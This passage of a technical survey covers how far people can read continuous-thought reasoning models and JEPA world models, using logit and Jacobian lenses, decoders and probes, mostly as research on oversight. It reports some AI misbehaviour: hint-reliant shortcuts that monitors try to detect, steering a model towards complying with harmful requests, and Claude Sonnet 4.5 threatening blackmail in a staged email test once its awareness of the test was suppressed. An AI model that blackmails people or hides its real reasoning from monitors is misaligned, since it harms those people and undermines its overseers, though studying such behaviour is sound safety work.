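The alignment applies only to the colon, so the six thoughts before it can take any form that helps. Even so, Shen and colleagues could often read them with the logit lens, described earlier, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden vector. For problems that CODI had answered correctly, they checked whether the right intermediate results appeared among the top five tokens. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. Some thoughts between those that decoded to results decoded to nothing obvious, and the team suggests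 these may be placeholders or stages of an unfinished calculation.

The team also tested whether the decoded results explained CODI's performance. It trained an ordinary GPT-2 to write out the same sort of results, such as "20, 7, 27", before answering. This model scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when the text included operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. CODI's thoughts may contain useful information that the logit lens misses. A bare list of results may also be harder to learn from than full equations.

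### Finding a whole calculation

A few correct numbers could appear among the top tokens by luck, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions. Their program started from the final answer and worked backwards through the thoughts. It checked that each result in a known correct solution appeared among the top 10 tokens and that the numbers used to calculate it appeared earlier.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. That rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the program could also use numbers from the question. The other three models tested, Coconut on Llama and both versions of CODI, reached 65% to 71% by this last standard, but only 8% to 17% without the question's numbers. They mostly stored results and relied on the question for the inputs. The program found solutions borrowed from unrelated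 problems at most 8% of the time, so the top 10 tokens aren't so varied that it could find any solution in them.

An overseer usually won't have the correct solution to look for, so the second method is to guess a step from the decoded numbers and then test the guess by editing the question. Suppose a thought about Carmen's puzzles decodes to 40. The model might have calculated 5 × 8 or added the 10 in the question to an earlier result of 30. If changing 8 sudokus to 9 turns the 40 into 45, multiplication is the better explanation.

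On 460 problems chosen to suit this method, it found a full set of supported steps for 93% of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 when one of three edits had to work for each step, and for 67% when all three had to work. The rate was up to 62 points lower for incorrect answers. A missing trace is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, but the method is also less able to explain wrong answers, which an overseer would most want explained.

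Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower with the larger Llama model than with GPT-2, while CODI's barely changed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also caution that the results may be due in large part to training on written solutions. If a model learned to reason in vectors during its original training, before seeing any written solutions, its vectors might not contain numbers that the logit lens can decode.

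### Whether the thoughts affect the answer

Editing a question shows that a thought changes with the problem, but not whether the model uses that thought to get its answer. Testing that requires changing the thoughts themselves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which they had trained to use five continuous thoughts.

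In one steering experiment, researchers trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then altered the model's vectors just enough that the probe classified a harmful request as harmless. If those vectors guide the response, the model should become more willing to comply. With LLaMA 3 8B, the change worked 50% of the time on written reasoning and 5% of the time on continuous thoughts. The gap was much smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 11.9% and 9.6%. Written reasoning usually runs to many more than five tokens, which gives an experimenter more vectors to alter.

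In the other experiment, the team gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different question. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after the swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with continuous thoughts, before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
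| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

Accuracy fell sharply when a model was given written reasoning that wasn't its own, but hardly changed when it was given continuous thoughts that weren't its own. Zhang, Tang and colleagues concluded that continuous thoughts are placeholders. That seems right for these models but too strong as a general claim. The team had trained them on ProntoQA, one of the two logic datasets on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that smaller models didn't need their continuous thoughts. A model that never had to use its thoughts in training is unlikely to start using them in a knowledge test.

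Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different result for arithmetic in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They replaced one thought at a time with a vector of zeros and let the rest of the calculation continue, testing Coconut and CODI on three base models with up to 4 billion parameters. On GSM8k, removing a single thought changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several of the models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. These models don't normally receive anything like a vector of zeros, so some answers may have changed more because of the strange input than because of the missing content.

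Removing a thought from the middle of the series often did the most damage. Li and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each thought to see when the model could first answer correctly. Extra thoughts soon stopped helping on commonsense questions, but on arithmetic the number of solved problems often kept rising up to the sixth thought.

They then changed one thought at a time and measured how much this altered the answer the model would give at each later thought. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next. Continuous thoughts often directly affected steps beyond the next one, and in Coconut an early thought commonly had its largest direct effect on the last. Reading decoded thoughts from left to right can therefore suggest a chain of reasoning that the model didn't follow, even if every number is correct.

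What a person can read from the model's thoughts also depends on the tool. For yes-or-no questions that the model answered differently on different runs, the team measured its support for each answer after every thought. The model's ordinary output strongly favoured one answer from early on, but a second readout, which used a separate fixed prompt, found substantial support for both until the final thought. An overseer using only the first readout would think that the model had settled on an answer several steps before it did.

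Zhang, Tang and colleagues also studied shortcuts, meaning patterns that give the right answer in training without reasoning. They altered a training set so that option C was correct 75% of the time. After Coconut training on it, about 70% of LLaMA 3 8B's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original set. In a second test, they trained the model on questions with added passages that hinted at the answer. It was then right almost every time when the passage supported the correct answer, 13% of the time with no passage, and almost never when the passage supported a wrong answer.

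The team attributes this to continuous thoughts, but it didn't train a separate model to write out its steps on the same rigged data, and such a model might have learned the same shortcuts. After the first training pass, which used only written steps, the misleading passages made about 20% of answers wrong. That rose to nearly 100% after the second pass, which introduced continuous thoughts, but by then the model had also seen the rigged data twice.

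### Catching a model that relies on a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared how well monitors could detect shortcuts in models with and without written reasoning. They added a hint to each question, such as a user saying that the answer is probably 1020. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

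Each monitor received only the run with the hint and had to determine whether the hint had changed the answer. The hints were always correct, so a monitor couldn't succeed by looking for wrong answers. All the models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Some wrote out their steps, some answered immediately, some used CODI, and some used SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that adds a decoder during training. The decoder learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought, and after training people can use it to turn thoughts into text.

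The models needed further training to use hints. Before it, a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8k from 55.5% to 30.7%. Afterward, CODI scored 94.5% with the hint and still about 54% without it.

The table gives some of the scores, each of which is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen case of hint reliance as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The text monitors are language models trained to classify the text, and the probes read the model's internal vectors at the answer. "New" questions come from a dataset not used for training. The scores for familiar questions are the scores for new ones plus the reported drops, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

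| Model | What the monitor reads | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Question answering, familiar | Question answering, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
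| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Immediate answer | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

On familiar maths problems, reading CODI's thoughts through the logit lens worked almost as well as reading written steps for detecting when a model relied on a hint. This reliance is easy to detect in written maths because the answer tends to contradict the working. For example, a model may work out 55 and then give the hinted answer, 60. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint, and in only 4% of the others.

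Written reasoning was much less useful for question answering, where several explanations can support the same answer. The reasoning did not mention the chosen option in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of the rest. To check that contradictions helped the monitor, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with reasoning from random questions. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

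Turning thoughts into text failed for these questions too. SIM-CoT's decoder turned every thought into almost the same phrase, beginning with "People", and the logit lens mostly produced unreadable fragments. On familiar questions, CODI's probe did much better than its text monitors, while SIM-CoT's probe did about as well as its text monitors. Both probes lost a lot of accuracy on the new dataset, where SIM-CoT's fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

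Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access to the model matter more than whether it reasons in words or vectors. That fits their results, but the best scores for question answering came from probing a model with no intermediate reasoning, so much of what the probes detected was probably in the model's state as it gave its answer. Scores for question answering were generally lower when the monitors used only the reasoning. The probes also needed labelled examples of the model relying on a hint, so they would miss any problem nobody had thought to label.

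### The Jacobian lens and its vocabulary

The logit lens suits Coconut and CODI partly because their thoughts come from the last layer, where the model normally applies the output matrix W. It works less well on earlier layers, which can store the same concept in a different direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference.

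The tool starts by asking how a small change to a hidden vector in one layer would alter the last hidden state, both at the current token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, gives the answer for one text. The researchers averaged these matrices over a thousand texts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for t′ ≥ t

where l is the layer and t and t′ are positions in the text. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

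lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

The norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Leaving out Jₗ gives the logit lens. Averaging over many texts identifies words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to output, whether or not it outputs them this time.

Suppose hidden vectors have two numbers. The output layer uses the first to score "soccer" and the second to score "spider", but an earlier layer stores them in the opposite order. If that layer's vector is (3, 1), the logit lens gives "soccer" the higher score. The correction multiplies the vector by the Jacobian, which represents the swap made by later layers. This turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), so "spider" gets the higher score.

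The researchers used the lens to change concepts as well as read them. In one test, they asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens partway up the network, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how strongly the hidden vector pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

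Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step like this, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model first finds the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. It is also evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction already contains some of "6", which would mean the swap changes the answer directly.

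None of the studies above ran the same test on continuous thoughts at a large scale. They zeroed thoughts, swapped whole thoughts or pushed them in one broad direction. Replacing 30 with 20 inside one of Coconut's thoughts and checking whether the answer fell by 10 would be a better test of whether the model used the number.

The lens also captures only a small part of the hidden vectors: the directions it picks out account for at most 10% of their variation, and some tasks hardly depend on them. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made Claude name French as the language of a Spanish passage, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that removing the most active of these directions cut multi-step reasoning to near zero while leaving fluent writing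 and simple recall largely intact. The lens may therefore show deliberate reasoning well and habits poorly, but nobody can yet predict which tasks rely on which.

The lens depends on a vocabulary because its formula uses W, which has one row for each token. It can identify only concepts that have a row. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words that a person has to put together, and a concept with no short name may not show up clearly. The result is also a list with no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without showing how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the network, most readings make no sense. A JEPA has no W, so the lens would have no tokens to rank.

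The lens works especially poorly for small numbers. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the directions that the lens finds, or it represents them differently from the number tokens. Either would be a problem for reading Coconut and CODI, whose most readable thoughts are mostly numbers.

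Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens on Claude models, whose internal workspace lasts for only one pass through the network. The studies of Coconut and CODI above used the logit lens. The Jacobian lens would probably reveal little more about the thoughts themselves, since the two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but it might help with the layers that process each thought afterwards. Researchers would need to recalculate the average that the lens uses, because in Coconut the last hidden state affects later positions directly, while in an ordinary model it can do so only through the chosen token.

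### What leading models do

No leading deployed model is publicly known to feed continuous thoughts back to itself in this way, and the Coconut and CODI studies above used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The recurrent depth reported for OpenAI's Astra is a related but different design. Anthropic says Claude makes up for the limits of a single pass by "thinking out loud" in text.

That text also reflects the model's reasoning only imperfectly. In a staged test where an email assistant could blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such concepts, the model began to threaten blackmail in some runs.

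### The targets that shape each vector

A JEPA rollout and a chain of continuous thoughts both pass a vector from one step to the next, but training shapes those vectors differently.

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | CODI | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector passed on | Predicted embedding of the next frame | Last hidden state, adjusted by a small extra network | Last hidden state |
| Direct target for that vector | Embedding of the real next frame | None | None |
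| What else shapes it | Later frames, in two-step rollouts | The teacher's state at the colon, and the answer | The words that come after the thoughts |
| Source of the training signal | Recordings of a robot | Written solutions | Written solutions |

In Coconut, two sets of thoughts have the same loss if they lead to the same probabilities for the later words. A model could store the number 30 in its second thought, where the logit lens would find it, or spread it over all six thoughts in a form that only its own later layers can use. The readable numbers that researchers have found are therefore a result of the model's training on text, and a different training method could remove them without making the model less accurate.

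CODI also trains the network to match a target vector, using the same L1 distance and stop-gradient as V-JEPA 2. But the target comes from the same network acting as a teacher, which processes a written solution, so the target shifts as the network learns. It applies only once, after the last thought, so many different sets of six thoughts could produce the right state at the colon. If the teacher represents a problem incorrectly, the student learns to match that error, although the penalty for a wrong answer pushes against this.

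A JEPA prediction has much less freedom than a continuous thought. With the encoder frozen, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, every number in the prediction has a target, and a scrambled version of the right embedding would have a large loss. The target comes from a real camera frame, so an engineer can measure errors without interpreting the embedding. But engineers can only check predictions about actions the robot takes, and for each movement the planner makes thousands of predictions about actions it never carries out.

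During training, SIM-CoT gives each thought its own target, one written step, but such a target doesn't guarantee that people can read the thought. In a test by Ferreira and colleagues on familiar maths problems, the text from SIM-CoT's decoder scored 0.83, while the logit lens, which needed no special training, scored 0.89 on the same model.

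## Can a predicted embedding be turned into a picture that people can check?

A JEPA has no output layer for images, so researchers who want to see its predictions must train an extra network, called a post-hoc decoder, to turn embeddings into pictures. The pictures are often recognisable, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the prediction and which come from the decoder.

### Training a decoder on a finished model

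Researchers first freeze the world model. They then give the decoder D the embedding of a real frame, E(x), and train it to reproduce that frame by minimising

‖D(E(x)) − x‖²

which is the squared difference between the two images, pixel by pixel. This needs no labels, because each frame is its own correct answer. After training, they apply D to a predicted embedding P(z, a), for which there may be no real frame at all.

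The planner never uses the picture, so it would choose the same movement without the decoder. Errors in the picture therefore don't harm the robot's performance. Even when the picture is good, the planner may not have relied on what a person sees in it.

Assran and colleagues trained a decoder for V-JEPA 2 on the Droid recordings. The decoder has roughly 300 million parameters, about as many as the predictor. The team wanted a tool for interpretation, so they chose a simple design that decodes each frame separately and without random sampling. A decoder that processed several frames together might keep drawing an object after it had disappeared from the embeddings.

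To test the predictor, the team recorded a movement in its own lab, then gave the model only the first frame and the recorded actions. In the decoded rollout, the arm moves, the shelf behind it stays still, and the cup travels with the closed gripper. The background is blurry throughout. By the last frame, the cup is slightly lower than it was in reality, which the team attributes to errors building up over the rollout.

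The team also ran the same arm movements through the model twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the decoded pictures, the cup moves with the arm when the gripper is closed and stays where it is when the gripper is open. Since the decoder is the same in both runs, the difference must come from the predicted embeddings, although the decoder may exaggerate it. Comparisons like this seem more informative than a single picture, and they don't require the robot to carry out either movement.

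### How close the pictures get

V-JEPA 2 represents a frame with 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 in the decoded picture. LeWorldModel's embedding has only 192 numbers, while a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528, so a decoder must produce 784 numbers for each one it receives.

That can still work if the scene is simple. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, trained a network to plan with a frozen LeWorldModel, and then trained separate decoders for TwoRooms, the simulated task with a dot and two rooms, and PushT, the one with the T-shaped block. The TwoRooms decoder reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, of 54.8 decibels on episodes it hadn't seen. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula is

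PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel value. Each extra 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error. A score of 54.8 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2% of the brightness range, too small for a person to notice.

PSNR is easy to misread because most of a typical frame is background that never changes. Bansal and colleagues therefore compared each decoder with a baseline that ignores the embedding and always outputs the average of all the images.

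| Task and test frames | Decoder's mean squared error | Error of the average image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, unseen episodes | 0.000006 | 0.0019 | 324 |
| PushT, frames set aside from the training data | 0.00068 | 0.0048 | 7.1 |
| PushT, 256 fresh frames | 0.0013 | 0.0047 | 3.7 |

In TwoRooms, the average image would score about 27 decibels even though it shows no dot in a definite place. The PushT decoder scores about 29 decibels on fresh frames. It scored nearly twice as high on frames set aside from the training data, presumably because it had trained on almost identical neighbouring frames. Bansal and colleagues recommend using the decoder's pictures to judge the block's position, not fine texture.

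Leaving out a small object hardly affects the score. Suppose a decoder reproduces a 224 × 224 image perfectly except that it omits a 10 × 10 pixel object, and each of those pixels is wrong by half the brightness range. The mean squared error is 100 × 0.25 / 50,176, or about 0.0005, which gives 33 decibels, a better score than the PushT decoder's.

### Details that the decoder fills in

If the embedding leaves out a detail, the decoder still has to fill in those pixels, and its training rewards the best guess. Suppose an encoder discards the colour of cups, and nine in ten cups in the decoder's training data were red and the rest were blue. If colours are written as (red, green, blue), the guess with the lowest average squared error is (0.9, 0, 0.1), a slightly purplish red. The decoder will draw every cup in that colour, including the blue ones, and someone looking at the picture would reasonably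 conclude that the model had represented a red cup.

Something similar seems to have happened with NVIDIA's LeWAM. Hegde and colleagues added moving distractors that didn't affect the task to their simulated scenes. The PushT task had a dot and a sliding bar, and the Lift task had two grey boxes larger than the object the arm had to pick up. They trained a small decoder on the frozen model, then decoded rollouts that followed recorded actions. In PushT, the distractors almost completely disappeared from the predicted frames. In Lift, the boxes were either missing or in the wrong place.

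Hegde and colleagues think the decoder hallucinated the misplaced boxes. This is plausible, because linear probes couldn't recover the distractors' positions from LeWAM's embeddings, and the boxes appeared in every Lift scene. The decoder could have learned that such scenes contain boxes without being able to tell where they were. For someone checking whether the arm will hit a box, a misplaced box may be worse than a missing one, because a picture with no boxes looks odd.

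Discarding the boxes was harmless only because they never affected the task. If the encoder has learned to ignore something that now matters, such as a glass just placed in the arm's path, no decoder can recover it.

The RoboJEPA decoder adds more content that isn't in the embeddings than the other decoders do. Zholus and colleagues used a diffusion model with about 800 million parameters, which turns random noise into video, guided by the embeddings. RoboJEPA predicts five embeddings per second, but the decoder produces 20 frames per second. Three of every four frames therefore have no embedding, and the decoder must generate the motion in between. If a gripper brushed a glass and moved away within a fifth of a second, the video could show an ordinary smooth movement instead. Zholus and colleagues point out that little usually happens in such a short gap.

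This decoder also processes neighbouring frames together, which makes the video smoother but could keep an object in the picture after the embeddings no longer encode it. V-JEPA 2's decoder can't do this because it decodes each frame separately.

In the cup example, a well-trained diffusion decoder would draw a clean red cup about nine times in ten and a clean blue one the rest of the time. Each picture would be more convincing than the purplish average but give no more information about the real cup. However, an engineer could decode the same embedding 20 times with different noise, and anything that changed between pictures could not have come from the embedding. Details that stayed the same could still come from the decoder if its training data never varied them.

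Zholus and colleagues needed only two denoising steps for each picture, and they say this is because the embeddings already determine most of a scene's appearance. Decoding the same embedding several times would test that explanation directly.

They used the decoder mainly to compare predictors of different sizes. This use is safer because the encoder and decoder stayed the same, so any difference between the videos had to come from the predictor. Only the larger predictors produced videos that showed the gripper touching an object or soft material folding. Smaller predictors blurred these events away.

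### Embeddings unlike any the decoder has seen

V-JEPA 2's decoder was trained only on embeddings of real frames. A predicted embedding may not match any real frame, particularly when the predictor has averaged over several possible outcomes. The decoder's training doesn't determine what it will draw in that case. It might produce a blur, or a clear picture of the nearest familiar scene, which would hide the mismatch.

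Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, dealt with this by training their decoder on predicted embeddings too. They were studying a two-level planner built on LeWorldModel. Their decoder minimised

‖D(z) − x‖² + 0.5 · ‖D(ẑ) − x‖²

where x is a real future frame, z is its true embedding and ẑ is the upper level's prediction of z. On true embeddings the decoder scored 36.89 decibels, and it also produced recognisable pictures from predicted ones.

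The added term can hide mistakes from people checking the pictures, because it trains the decoder to draw what really happened even when the prediction is wrong. If the predictor always placed the block five pixels too low, the decoder could learn to draw it five pixels higher. The picture would then be correct, but the planner would still use the incorrect embedding. Assran and colleagues noticed that their model placed the cup too low, and this kind of training might have hidden that error.

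It also doesn't cover every prediction the planner makes. The predictions used in training followed recorded actions, while the planner searches freely over macro-actions. When Caselli and colleagues decoded the sub-goals this search chose, the pictures were diffuse and showed no clear position for the block.

Here the blur pointed to a real fault. When the team gave the lower level embeddings of real future frames as sub-goals, it succeeded in 73% of PushT trials, so it could follow good sub-goals. The best version that planned its own sub-goals without constraints, and replanned as it went, succeeded in 39%. The team also measured the error of the upper level's two successive predictions against the recorded future.

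| Macro-actions | Error of first prediction | Error of second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| From the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search tries to match the second prediction to the goal, so that prediction's error is tiny. The first prediction is the sub-goal that the lower level must reach, and it is more than four times as far from the recorded route as the one predicted from recorded macro-actions. Some of that distance could reflect a different but workable route, but the low success rate and the blurry pictures suggest that much of it doesn't. The search appears to have found macro-actions whose predicted final state is very close to the goal but whose predicted intermediate state is one the robot can't reach.

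Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions from the training recordings. The decoded sub-goals became sharper, and the success rate rose from 39% to 49%. It reached 64% when the planner also followed a fixed list of sub-goals instead of repeatedly choosing new ones.

### What a blurry picture means

A decoded picture may be blurry because the decoder is too weak to draw a detail that is in the embedding, because the encoder dropped the detail, or because the predictor blended several outcomes. In the last case, the blur is a useful sign that the prediction is unreliable.

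A decoded prediction can be compared with a decoded true embedding, D(E(x)), where x is the frame that actually followed. Bansal and colleagues show the real frames, the decoded true embeddings and the decoded predictions in three rows. In PushT, the decoded true embeddings were already blurry, so the predictor didn't cause that blur. The predicted block stayed close to the real one over all five steps.

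In TwoRooms, the decoded true embeddings matched the real frames almost perfectly, so any remaining difference between the decoded predictions and the real frames had to come from the predictor. In one episode, the predictor's first step was accurate, but then the decoded dot stalled against the dividing wall while the real one went through the doorway. The distance between the predicted and true embeddings also jumped, although the later steps were incomplete and their figures aren't strictly comparable with the first. The pictures showed that the prediction was wrong but not why, and in their discussion Bansal and colleagues describe the error differently, as the predictor smoothly crossing a wall that it shouldn't.

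A difference between a real frame and its decoded true embedding can come from the encoder as well as the decoder, although Bansal and colleagues attribute it to the decoder alone. If LeWAM's encoder drops a grey box, the box will be missing or misplaced in the decoded true embedding however good the decoder is. One way to separate the two causes is to train larger and larger decoders. A detail that stays blurry as the decoder grows probably isn't in the embedding.

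Hegde and colleagues' pictures have the same ambiguity. The T-shaped block is in the right place but its rotation is blurry, both in pictures decoded from the model's input frames and in those decoded from its predictions. The predictor can't have caused the blur in the decoded input frames, so that blur must come from the encoder, the decoder or both.

### Checks that could separate these cases

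Comparing decoded predictions with decoded true embeddings requires knowing what really happened. It works for recordings, simulations and movements the robot has already made, but not for a plan that somebody wants to approve in advance. Two other checks would help in that case.

| Check | What a bad result suggests | What it can miss | Papers that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the decoded prediction with the decoded true embedding | The prediction is wrong | Details that the encoder dropped, which are missing from both | Assran and colleagues; Bansal and colleagues; Caselli and colleagues |
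| Encode the picture and compare the result with the predicted embedding | The picture misrepresents the embedding, or no real scene has that embedding | Details that the decoder added and the encoder ignores | Apparently none of those above |
| Leave some objects out of the decoder's training, then decode scenes that contain them | The decoder replaces unfamiliar objects with familiar ones | Whether the encoder had dropped the object anyway | Apparently none of those above |

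An engineer could check a decoded picture by encoding it again and measuring its distance from the predicted embedding ẑ, which is ‖E(D(ẑ)) − ẑ‖ for an encoder E and decoder D. Suppose the encoder represents a cup's position p as two numbers, (p, 2p), and the predictor outputs (3, 8), which no real cup could produce. A decoder that had learned to use only the first number would draw a clear cup at position 3. Encoding that picture gives (3, 6), which is a distance of 2 from (3, 8), so the picture doesn't match the embedding the planner used. Real decoders are imperfect, so the engineer would need to compare this distance with its usual size for real frames.

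The same check does not catch the red that the decoder invented. The encoder ignores colour, so it gives a red cup and a blue cup the same embedding, and the distance is zero whichever one the decoder draws. The engineer could catch the error by recolouring the cup in the picture and encoding the picture again. If the embedding barely moved, the colour in the original picture carried no information about the prediction. The same test would work for removing a box or moving a hand, and it would show whether the planner's cost function could respond to the change at all.

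Holding objects out of the decoder's training tests more directly whether a picture reflects the embedding or what the decoder learned to draw. If a decoder has never been trained on a green mug and still draws one correctly, the shape and colour must have come from the embedding. A failure is harder to interpret, because the decoder may be unable to draw something new. Assran and colleagues came closest to this test by decoding scenes from a lab that doesn't appear in Droid. The robot, shelf and cup were recognisable, but Droid contains plenty of robots and household objects, so this tested a new room more than new objects. Bansal and colleagues held out whole episodes in TwoRooms, but the rooms and the dot were the same as in training.

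### Would a model that generates pixels avoid the problem?

Training a model to reproduce images encourages it to keep details that a JEPA would drop. Hegde and colleagues built RecWAM, one such model, for comparison. It predicts a compressed code that its decoder can turn back into a frame. Averaged over six tasks, linear probes on RecWAM's code accounted for 73% of the variation in the distractors' positions, compared with zero for LeWAM. A picture from RecWAM is therefore much more likely than one from LeWAM to show a box where it really is.

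Training on images doesn't guarantee this, however. The group also tested a version of Dreamer, an older world model that learns by reconstructing images. The probes accounted for 81% of the variation in the distractors' positions in Lift, but only 1% in a similar task with a can, and none in a task with two arms. The model may have encoded the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read. Still, people can't assume that a model represents an object just because it has learned to draw frames containing it.

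Generated video can also be convincing but wrong. Like a post-hoc decoder, a video model fills in whatever it can't determine with something typical. But the details a video model fills in are part of its own prediction, so a viewer at least sees what the model predicted.

A decoded picture may not show what the planner used to choose an action. Planning with Cosmos also relied on distances between embeddings, so its video would have been a by-product, like a JEPA's decoded pictures. When Hegde and colleagues tested Dreamer, the software ranked candidate actions by decoding each rollout and measuring its pixel error against the goal image, so the pictures did affect the choice.

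Even then, a person might notice that a glass had vanished from the picture when the planner's score had hardly changed, because the cost function adds up errors over the whole image. The missing object in the earlier example would add only about 0.0005 to the mean squared error, and a slight change in lighting across the background could easily add more.

A world model that generates pixels leaves fewer details for a decoder to invent, which makes it easier to spot something unexpected. But those details may still be wrong, and they may not influence the action.

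### How many pictures could a person look at?

V-JEPA 2-AC makes 8,000 predictions in the 16 seconds it takes to choose a movement. If each were turned into a picture, a person looking at two pictures a second would see 32 of them in that time, or 0.4%. Looking at all 8,000 would take more than an hour, and looking at those for a task of 18 movements would take 20 hours. The 45,000 predictions behind a single LeWorldModel plan on PushT would take over six hours to view.

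A decoder could draw every candidate the planner considers more easily than a person could check them all. V-JEPA 2's decoder is about the size of the predictor, so drawing every candidate might roughly double the computation.

LePlanner reduces the number of predictions to 20. Its network drafts a five-step plan, uses the world model to predict the results, and revises the plan three times. A person could look at all 20 predictions in about 10 seconds. But they would learn little about the alternatives, because the network has learned which plans to propose and doesn't search through thousands of others.

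When a planner searches over possible movements, it makes sense to decode only the one it is about to make. That gives 18 pictures for the whole task, which anyone can check. These pictures are a biased sample, though, because the search tends to choose movements that look good due to the predictor's mistakes. Checking a few rejected movements as well wouldn't correct this. Comparing each decoded prediction with the next camera frame would help, and the engineer could stop the robot when the two began to diverge.

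Sub-goals may be the best thing to decode, because there are few of them and the lower level acts on them directly. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* decodes its robot arm's sub-goals into pictures of intermediate positions on the way to the goal. But some of that system's failures came from misjudging depth, and in a slightly blurry picture a gripper a centimetre off may look much the same as one in the right place.

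## What do probes and interventions find inside JEPA representations?

A decoded picture may not reveal that a gripper is a centimetre out of place, but a probe can estimate its position as a number. Researchers have used probes to read positions, speeds and directions of movement from several JEPAs, sometimes very accurately. They have done far less work on which of these quantities affect a planner's choice of action. Testing that requires an intervention, where a researcher changes an embedding and checks whether the action changes to match.

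### What a probe can and can't establish

To make a probe for speed, researchers gather clips in which they already know how fast an object is moving, and run them through the frozen encoder. They fit a small model that estimates the speed from the embedding, then test it on new clips. The simplest version is a linear probe:

estimate = w · z + b

where z is the embedding, w holds a weight for each number in it, and b is a constant. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

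A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can recover quantities that a linear probe can't, because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum. If an embedding stored a box's width and height, for example, a nonlinear probe could estimate the area by multiplying them, even if the encoder had never computed the area. A large enough probe could even estimate speed from raw video. Success with a linear probe is therefore better evidence that the encoder has computed a quantity than success with a nonlinear one. But if a nonlinear probe fails, that is better evidence that the encoder has discarded the quantity than a linear probe's failure would be.

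Even if a linear probe can read a quantity perfectly from the embedding, the planner may not use it. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) argues that a quantity must be linearly readable to affect a JEPA planner, because the planner's cost is a distance between embeddings. But a quantity that isn't linearly readable could still affect the planner, since anything that moves the embedding changes that distance.

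Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (10p, 0.01c), where p is a cup's position in metres and c is 1 if the cup is cracked and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can recover c exactly by multiplying the second number by 100, but the planner uses both numbers as they are. Moving the cup by 10 cm changes the embedding by 1, while cracking it changes the embedding by only 0.01, so the planner would treat a crack as no worse than a 1 mm error in position.

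### Probes on models that plan

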